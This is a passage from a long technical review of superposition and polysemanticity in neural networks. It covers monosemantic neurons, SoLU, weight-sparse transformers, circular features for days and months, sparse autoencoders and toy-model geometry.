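Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that just missed the cutoff. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

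The monosemantic neurons all added a negative constant to their input, which kept weak interference from activating them. So Jermyn and colleagues started all the constants near −1. No neuron was active and the network couldn't learn, so they let the constants drift slowly towards zero until neurons became active. Networks trained this way were mostly monosemantic at every learning rate and performed as well as before.

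Even the cleanest networks had a small group of thoroughly mixed neurons: 33 with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64 and 130 with 128. Together these neurons computed a linear correction to the network's output, so they were useful. Monosemantic neurons became rarer as the average number of active features per input rose, and almost none were left at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions.

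The results on width fit the capacity theory. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks whose constants started negative had slightly higher losses than ordinary ones. With more than 512 neurons, which exceeds the number of features, they had slightly lower losses. Mixing therefore seems to help when neurons are scarce and to be an avoidable accident when they are plentiful. Neurons are probably scarce in language models, if GPT-3 really can recognise more people than it has neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by removing connections at random before training, but removing even a modest number raised the loss considerably.

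### Attempts in language models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get cleaner neurons in full-size language models by changing the nonlinearity. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by the softmax of all the inputs in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Neurons with large inputs therefore suppress the others. The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (½, ½, ½, ½). A feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons loses three-quarters of its strength.

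SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. The researchers then added a layer normalisation step, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size. With this step, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones within 5% of their size.

To measure the effect on neurons, some of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from each matching ordinary model, without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and decided whether one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The gain was smaller at 64 layers, from 33% to 42%. One neuron in a SoLU model responded to numbers only when they referred to a count of people, and three others responded to the word "die" in German,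 Dutch and Afrikaans respectively.

The extra normalisation step complicates this success. It can enlarge a vector that SoLU has just shrunk, so features spread over many neurons may still pass through at low activity, which the raters didn't examine. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others. They later lost confidence in ratings based only on strong activations. The model without the normalisation step may give a better idea of how much suppressing spread-out features hurts performance, although part of the drop could come from training difficulties unrelated to superposition.

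Measurements can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that standard measures do not account for whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers would seem to combine two concepts, but it might only detect the word.

Researchers disagree about whether monosemanticity is worth encouraging. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, calls the question unsettled and cites studies with opposite answers. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that reducing monosemanticity improves a model's performance, and drew on evidence that larger models have less of it. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent relation between monosemanticity and model size. On a proxy calculated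 from neurons' input weights and constants, Pythia-410M scored higher than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B scored lower than Pythia-1.4B.

Yan and colleagues then added a penalty on correlated MLP activations to direct preference optimisation, a method that fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama models, the penalty made the activations for different texts less alike and improved the fine-tuning results. This is some evidence that more varied activations are useful, but little evidence about single neurons. If two features lie along (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2), their activation vectors are perpendicular and the penalty on their correlation is zero, yet both neurons respond to both features.

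### Transformers with almost no connections

The best evidence that an autoregressive model can have monosemantic neurons comes from models in which most weights are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four. Spreading a concept over many neurons requires many connections, so limiting connections favors keeping each concept in one place. It also makes the individual coordinates of the residual stream meaningful, unlike in ordinary transformers, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

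The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it alone, with everything else fixed at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task.

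In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues also checked the circuit's components on the full range of training data and found that some but not all were exactly monosemantic there too.

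A model trained to predict the next token can therefore have some monosemantic neurons. None of these studies produced a language model in which every neuron is monosemantic, and even in this small circuit, whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on what counts as one feature. The neuron for the type of quotation mark could represent one property with two values, or it could equally represent two features with opposite signs, as in the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe.

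Researchers can also use the circuits to predict a model's mistakes. One model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to choose the wrong closing bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can be explained individually. It examines one of the Python models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained this way, far more than in the ordinary ones.

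For a model of a given total size, making the weights sparser worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have therefore begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with small networks that translate between the two sets of activations at every layer. They hope to use the sparse model as a readable substitute for the ordinary one, whose own neurons stay mixed, but the results so far are preliminary.

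## The view that there is no single list of features to find

Superposition and accidents of training are rival explanations of mixed neurons, but both assume that the neurons mix a definite set of features. A third view is that there may be no such set. Some of what a language model computes may have no direction of its own, or no meaning that anyone could state without describing the rest of the computation. Two different lists of features may also describe the same model equally well.

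Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates several claims that researchers often conflate, including the weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version, that all or nearly all features have directions, much more speculative. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders also relies on what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, usually without stating it. This is the assumption that every variable a model represents has one meaning, which a person can understand by looking at that variable alone.

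The strong claim and the monosemanticity assumption are logically independent. A network might compute entirely with directions, many of which have no meaning a person would recognise. Or every variable might have a clear meaning, while the network stores some of them in a more complicated form than a direction. The strong feature hypothesis combines the two claims, so if it is true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings describes everything the model computes.

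The hypothesis matters for safety because Elhage and colleagues raised the idea of checking a model by going through all its features. Smith argues that such a check could guarantee safety only if the strong hypothesis held. The weak claim is enough for researchers who only want to find examples of worrying features.

### Reasons for doubt

It is hard to say what counts as one meaning. "Dog" covers many breeds, and nothing settles whether a model should have one feature for dogs, one for greyhounds or both. Smith imagines a network that has three directions for colours and three for shapes, and represents a red circle by adding the directions for red and circle. As with the French questions, a large dictionary could instead learn an element for each of the nine combinations, which would hide that the network represents colour and shape separately. A big enough dictionary could even have one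 element for every activation vector in its training data.

Some variables may have a clear role but no counterpart in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is hard to identify from the program's inputs and outputs alone. If a transformer had such a counter, the usual method of reading the texts that activate an element would probably fail to identify it, even if the counter had its own direction.

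A unit's meaning may also depend on what later layers do with it. Smith used sparse autoencoders to study how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found units that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the texts that most strongly activated these units suggested something more specific. Both descriptions could be right, since the first describes the units' role in that computation and the second describes their strongest activations.

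Finally, a model may know something without representing it explicitly. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that knowledge can be tacit, meaning that it consists in how a system behaves and not in any internal statement. A chess player may move knights correctly without an internal copy of the rule. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer one move to another because of a deep search through possible continuations, without storing the reason in any single place. Templeton and colleagues took the London boroughs missing from their dictionary as a sign that many features remained to be found, but that follows only if a model needs a direction for everything it knows.

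However, AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Like the loop counter, the example shows only that the strong hypothesis could fail.

### Days and months in circles

More direct evidence comes from features that seem to need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a multidimensional feature as one whose value is a list of numbers instead of a single number. Many such features are combinations of simpler ones. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, so two one-dimensional features could represent them. Dog breeds might each have their own perpendicular direction, with only one active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it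 into parts that are independent or that never occur together.

Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how nearly a feature could be split. For a two-dimensional feature, they rotated the axes to make the two coordinates as independent as possible and measured how much information they still shared. They also looked for the line through the plane that came close to the most data points. A circle is hard to split by either measure, because its coordinates remain related at every rotation and a straight line can pass through at most two of seven points on it.

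To find candidates, the researchers grouped dictionary elements that pointed in similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from each group separately and examined the result. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

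The next experiments tested whether models use the circles. The models had to name the day that falls a given number of days after another, or the month that falls a given number of months after another. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have such a structure without being able to calculate with it.

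Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to locate the circle in the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They moved the activation to the circle's point for a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about that different day or month. The plane therefore carries nearly all the information about the starting day or month that these tasks need.

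### One feature or seven

When a model represents a set of concepts as points on a circle, individual directions no longer correspond to individual meanings. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The inner product with Monday's direction is then 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A second inner product, with a perpendicular direction in the same plane, separates the days in each pair. The activation is still a sum of two directions scaled by two numbers, but the numbers represent a day only as a pair, and neither has a meaning by itself.

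But the same plane could hold seven ordinary features in superposition, like the three features at 120 degrees. A neuron that responds only when the reading along Monday's direction exceeds 0.8 detects Monday and no other day. The two descriptions fit the seven points equally well, but differ on whether the positions between days mean anything and whether the model calculates with the angle.

Some evidence suggests that the positions between concepts such as weekdays also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Such a curve or surface is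 called a feature manifold. Moving the activation along the weekday curve took the model's preferred answer through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line from one day to another made probability jump between days that weren't neighbours and sometimes go to unrelated tokens.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday experiment on the same model but intervened in layer 2, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had used layer 28, close to the output. The effect was now step-like, with the model's predictions barely changing near each day and changing quickly between days. A late intervention passes almost directly into the output scores, so its effect can look smooth even if the rest of the model treats the days as separate states.

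Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the positions between days on the ring represent anything. Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that left it unclear which of two days was meant mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, not around it.

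These results favour seven states arranged in a circle, though the circle may only reflect how words occur together in text. They don't establish whether other manifolds also consist of discrete states, because weekdays are already discrete and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work. It is also uncertain how reliably low sensitivity to small changes identifies the states a model uses.

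The evidence that models calculate with the angle has weakened too. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round a circle of months. When the researchers copied the part of the activation that held the answer from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

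The model does the addition with 28 neurons in layer 18, which it also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. A circle for the resulting month appears only in layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the starting month also changes the number that the model adds. But it means the model doesn't calculate with the month circle. The addition still uses circular features, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues therefore still found multidimensional features, but in a different part of the computation.

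### Sparse dictionaries and circles

A sparse autoencoder can describe a circle exactly with four elements, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis. It has an incentive to use more because, as with the French questions, one element that points straight at a vector incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two that add up to it. If M evenly spaced elements share the circle and an ideal encoder always combines the two nearest, the coefficients add up on average to

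(M/π) tan(π/M).

This is 1.27 for 4 elements, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, so extra elements keep lowering the sparsity penalty by smaller and smaller amounts, even though the plane has only two dimensions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that they did cover it with many elements, each active on a short arc.

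This could leave fewer elements for everything else. Suppose feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and an autoencoder that gives it Mᵢ elements has an average loss of Lᵢ(Mᵢ) when it is active. If the features don't interfere, the best dictionary divides its M elements to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(Mᵢ).

An on-or-off feature needs only one dictionary element, so the next element should go to the next most common feature. But training might keep assigning elements to a common circular feature, because each added element slightly lowers the loss on many texts. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, with a single manifold and many on-or-off features, a dictionary of 100 million elements found only 3 million features.

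The problem almost disappeared when Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary. Adding elements beyond about two per dimension then brought no further improvement. This is probably because an element relies on a fixed threshold to respond only to a short arc, and the arc widens as the distance grows. With a threshold of 0.9, an element responds to points within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1 but within 63 degrees at radius 2. This case is more realistic, because distances from the centre vary in the circles that Engels and colleagues found. Michaud and colleagues also saw little sign of densely packed elements in dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B, but they left open whether dictionaries waste elements on manifolds in practice.

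Dictionaries for real models seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 or 16 elements per dimension. They use "capture" for cases where a small, fixed group of elements spans the space that contains a manifold, and "shattering" for cases where each element covers a separate piece. They mostly found a mixture they call "dilution", in which many overlapping elements share the manifold and no small group accounts for it. Among the elements for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

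A single element can then be misleading even if it has a neat description. A researcher learns little about how the model represents time from an element for years ending in 7, and raising that element alone may push the activation off the manifold. Different sets of elements can also cover the same curve equally well, which may be one reason repeated training runs yield different dictionaries. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes single concepts also being split over several elements in vision models.

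Bhalla and colleagues tried to reconstruct manifolds by measuring which elements tend to be active together and which exclude each other. They found groups of elements for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected group for measurement error in scientific texts. Grouping elements by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well. Bhalla and colleagues consider their method an unreliable workaround until autoencoders can search for manifolds directly.

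### Widening the definition of a feature

Defenders of the linear view can accept all this and allow features to have several dimensions. Engels and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis has usually made two claims: activations are sparse sums of features, and each feature lies along one line. They keep the first and replace the second, so that

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ,

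where fᵢ is now a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ places it in a small subspace of the activation space. The subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. If every list has only one number, this is the original formula. Superposition still makes sense and occurs when the dimensions of the subspaces add up to more than d.

The wider view includes circles and other curves, but there is still little evidence that it describes language models. Engels and colleagues, who call their evidence preliminary, found few multidimensional features they could interpret and did not know whether their method had missed others or few exist. The wider view also leaves most of Smith's objections unanswered, because a loop counter stored in a plane is no easier to infer from the text than one stored along a line, and tacit knowledge is not stored in any subspace.

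In the broader sense, "monosemantic" describes a subspace, or a group of dictionary elements, whose state depends on only one feature. The weekday plane nearly meets this definition. Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, activations for the same day were scattered almost as widely as the distance between neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together, so the position in the plane reliably identifies the day only after one accounts for the context.

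An element that responds only to Wednesday can be monosemantic as well. It represents one value of the day-of-the-week feature, while the plane represents the whole feature. The element may be more useful for detecting mentions of Wednesday, and the plane for changing one day into another. Anyone counting the features in a layer must first decide whether the days of the week are one feature or seven.

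## The optimal solution when a few features share a few dimensions

Researchers studying a language model have to decide what its features are before they can ask how the model arranges them. A toy model avoids this difficulty because its designers choose the features. Elhage and colleagues built the best-known toy model to find out how a network with d dimensions should store n features when n is larger than d.

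### The toy model

Each input is a list of n feature values, x₁ to xₙ. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the other values. The network compresses the list into d dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the vector aᵢ along which the network writes feature i, so h is again the sum x₁a₁ + … + xₙaₙ. To rebuild feature i, the network takes the inner product of h with the same vector aᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the average of

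Σᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a real model, some features help with the task more than others, and the importances imitate this.

Like the network of Scherlis and colleagues, this network can drop a feature, give it its own dimension, or let it share dimensions with other features.

### Why a linear network gains nothing from sharing

Without the ReLU, sharing never helps. If the constants make the average error zero, the loss of the linear network is proportional to

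Σᵢ vᵢ(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ(aᵢ·aⱼ)².

The first sum is lowest when every feature has a vector of length 1. The second sum penalises interference, whether the inner product is positive or negative.

Three features in a plane show how the two sums trade off. If the network drops the least important feature, feature 3, and gives the other two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the loss is v₃. If it places all three vectors 120 degrees apart, the best length is √(2/3), and the loss is the average importance, (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/3. Dropping feature 3 therefore gives a lower loss unless all three features are equally important, in which case the losses are equal.

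*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short general proof that, when features are equally important, a linear network can't do better than giving d features a dimension each. The network lowers the loss by an amount proportional to Σ(2λᵢ − λᵢ²), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Each term is at most 1, and at most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum can't exceed d. Giving d features a dimension each reaches that limit. The frequency p affects only the constant of proportionality, so making the features sparser doesn't change the result.

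### Inputs with one active feature

The ReLU changes this because it treats positive and negative interference differently. To see the effect, Elhage and colleagues grouped the inputs by how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ.

Here Lₖ adds up the average loss for every possible set of k active features. With five features and p = 0.05, no feature is active on 77% of inputs, exactly one on 20%, and two or more on only 2%. L₀ only penalises positive constants, so L₁ largely decides how the network should arrange the features. When the active feature has the value 1, L₁ takes the form

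Σᵢ vᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖aᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vⱼ ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first sum measures how well the network rebuilds the active feature, and the second measures false readings of inactive ones. As with the three features at 120 degrees, negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active. A negative constant can remove small positive interference, but it also weakens the reading of the active feature.

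With equal importances, no constants and vectors of length 1, the only remaining error comes from false readings, so the network has to minimise the sum of ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all pairs. This amounts to placing points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. Elhage and colleagues compare it to the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their energy. Unlike electrons, which repel each other at any distance, two features stop interfering once they are 90 degrees apart.

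In d dimensions, at most 2d nonzero vectors can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and a set of 2d vectors meets this condition only if it consists of d opposite pairs on perpendicular axes. A network can therefore store twice as many features as it has dimensions without any loss on inputs with one active feature. Adding any more features causes some positive interference.

The argument requires np to be small, not just p. With 400 features and p = 0.05, about 20 features are active at once, and inputs with a single active feature almost never occur. The argument can still apply within small groups of features if the vectors in each group are perpendicular to those in every other group. Then only features in the same group can interfere, and usually at most one of them is active.

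### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If they are equally important, with v₁ = v₂ = 1, the network can dedicate the dimension to feature 1. It then rebuilds feature 1 perfectly, and its best guess for feature 2 is always the average value, p/2. The loss is the variance of feature 2. The average of x₂² is p/3, so the variance is

p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the network can store the features as an opposed pair, with a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1 and no constants. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active and x₁ is larger, the first output is too low by x₂ and the second is zero, which is also too low by x₂. Both errors equal the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

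p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The pair has the lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means when p is below 4/7.

| p | Loss with a dedicated dimension | Loss with an opposed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |

At p = 0.1 the pair's loss is about a ninth of the loss with a dedicated dimension, and at p = 0.9 it is almost three times as high.

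The exact threshold depends on how the features vary. Shi and colleagues analyze the same example with features that are either 0 or 1 and find that the pair has a lower loss than dropping one feature when p is below ½. This assumes the network predicts 0 for the dropped feature. If it predicts the feature's average value instead, the threshold falls to ⅓.

If feature 2 has importance v while feature 1 keeps importance 1, the pair costs (1 + v)p²/6. Dropping feature 2 costs v(p/3 − p²/4). For v up to 1, the pair is better when

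p < 4v/(2 + 5v).

The threshold is 0.44 when feature 2 is half as important as feature 1, and 0.16 when it is a tenth as important. If feature 2 is more important, feature 1 becomes the candidate for dropping, and the same formula applies with 1/v in place of v.

### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues compared calculations like these with trained networks. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency p from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The resulting diagram had three regions, in which the networks stored only the first feature, only the second, or both as an opposed pair. A diagram calculated from the three candidate solutions looked similar.

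"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the change from one region to the next a phase change, as when water freezes. In the calculated diagram, the losses of two solutions cross at the boundary, so the best weights jump from one solution to the other. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for a network without constants and found that, when the weights can vary freely, the best weights sometimes move gradually between a dedicated dimension and an opposed pair. This explained a blurry area in the diagram for trained networks.

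McGrath also found a solution that the original calculation had left out. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be close to a₁ = a₂ = 1/√2. The network rebuilds each feature as (x₁ + x₂)/2, so it stores their average and can't distinguish them. The loss is p/3 − p²/4. Without constants, the loss from a dedicated dimension is p/3, because the network predicts 0 for the dropped feature. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.098 with the average and 0.3 with a dedicated dimension.

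With constants, the two solutions have equal losses, but opposed vectors can still beat a dedicated dimension when the two features are equally important. If the network uses the vectors 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds p/2 to each output, the loss before the ReLU is again p/3 − p²/4. The ReLU then lowers the loss by replacing the few negative outputs with zero, which is closer to the true values. At p = 0.9 the reduction is less than a tenth of a percent, but it means that a dedicated dimension can be strictly best only if one feature is more important than the other.

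The diagram for three features in two dimensions also has sharp boundaries. For the calculated version, Elhage and colleagues compared solutions that drop one feature with solutions that oppose two features and give the third its own dimension. They left out the arrangement with the three vectors 120 degrees apart. With equal importances, vectors of length 1 and no constants, that arrangement has a loss of about 3p²/8 when p, the probability that a feature is active, is small. Opposing two features and giving the third its own dimension has a slightly lower loss, p²/3. The vectors are at least 90 degrees apart in both arrangements, so both reconstruct inputs with one active feature equally well. The difference comes from inputs with two active features, which make it better to give one feature its own dimension even though all three are equally important and rare.

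These boundaries depend on the network's activation function. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When the features were somewhat sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions as opposed pairs, while the most important ones kept their own. All the features shared dimensions only when they were very sparse.

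Another experiment varied p with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The researchers divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of features that the network stored. As the features became sparser, this ratio stayed close to ½ over a wide range of p instead of falling steadily. In that range, the network arranged the features in opposed pairs. Pairs are the densest arrangement without positive interference, which probably explains why they are so stable.

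Elhage and colleagues then calculated each feature's capacity, which they call its dimensionality. The values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Positive interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ | None |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | ½ | None |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ | Some |
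| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ | Some |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. In each shape, each feature's capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

Some arrangements that look like one large shape are combinations of smaller ones. For example, five points on a sphere in three dimensions can form a triangle around the equator with one point at each pole. The poles are perpendicular to the triangle, so the three features on the equator share two dimensions and the two at the poles share the third. This gives the features on the equator a capacity of ⅔ each and those at the poles ½ each, rather than the ⅗ each would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. The features of a large network can likewise form many small groups that don't interfere with each other, which limits how many interfering features are active at once.

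The shapes also change when one feature differs from the rest. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in a plane, each active on 5% of inputs, and the features formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution was to drop it and arrange the other four features in two opposed pairs.

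Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their toy model. Shi and colleagues point out that the quadratic network that Scherlis and colleagues analysed tends to put features that share dimensions in one large block instead of several small shapes. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original researchers, later reported that the shapes were often cleaner when there were more features to fit into the space and when training lasted longer.

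### What mathematicians can prove about the shapes

Ivanov and colleagues explain part of the pattern. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the capacities always added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions, d, which is the largest possible total. They then proved that if the total is exactly d, every feature vector is an eigenvector of WWᵀ. Eigenvectors of this matrix with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features fall into groups that don't interfere with each other. Within each group, the vectors form a tight frame, which means they cover all directions in their subspace evenly.

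All five shapes in the table are tight frames, and so are many less regular arrangements. The theorem therefore narrows the possible shapes but doesn't determine which one has the lowest loss. It also assumes that the capacities reach their maximum, which the researchers observed in their networks but did not prove. With very sparse features, some networks fell slightly short of that maximum, and a few of their features did not belong to a single group.

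Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved directly that sharing lowers the loss, but for networks that use an odd power such as t³ instead of a ReLU. Their features can be positive or negative, and the cubic network can have more than d³ of them. When p is below about 1/d³, sharing can lower the loss by an amount proportional to pd³, while perpendicular vectors can lower it only by an amount proportional to pd, so the advantage of sharing grows as d². Cubing shrinks small values much more than large ones. An interfering value of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while a signal of 1 stays at 1. Negative interference remains, so its removal by a ReLU is not the only reason sharing can be optimal.

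Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed results for the ReLU network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They derived an exact formula for the loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active on every input. For networks with two dimensions, they looked for critical points, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. These include minima and also saddle points, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

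Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points if the vectors and constants have the right sizes. If there are more features than corners, the network drops the extra features. For more than eight features, they conjecture that a regular polygon that includes every feature is a critical point if and only if the number of features is a multiple of four. They say their list of critical points is incomplete.

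With six equally important features, the main polygons compare as follows.

| Shape | Features dropped | Length of each vector | Constant | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 1 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 0 | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.048 |

The square rebuilds its four features perfectly. The hexagon stores all six, but less accurately. A feature with the value 1 produces a reading of 1.13 for itself and 0.25 for each of its two neighbours, and a feature with a value below 0.35 produces no reading. Under extreme sparsity, the hexagon still has the lowest loss of the three, because storing every feature roughly reduces the loss more than storing only some of them perfectly.

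### Training doesn't always reach the best shape

A network may not learn the solution with the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues trained networks with six features in a plane. The loss stayed level for long periods, which matched the known critical points, and then dropped suddenly. Some networks moved from a four-sided arrangement to a pentagon, but the researchers never saw one move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon has a lower loss. They started many of these runs close to a four-sided arrangement to observe such transitions, so the runs don't show how often ordinary training gets stuck.

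Elhage and colleagues also found that training did not easily move a network from one shape to another. To find the best solution in two dimensions, they had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

Chen and colleagues also studied Bayesian learning, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the training examples. With few examples, it favours simple solutions that occupy a large region of the space of weights, even if their loss is somewhat higher. The loss matters more as the number of examples grows, so the best arrangement can depend on the amount of data as well as on the features. Their theory predicted that the most probable shape would change from a pentagon to a hexagon at about 600 examples, and in their simulations it changed between 600 and 700.

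### When a feature should have a dimension to itself

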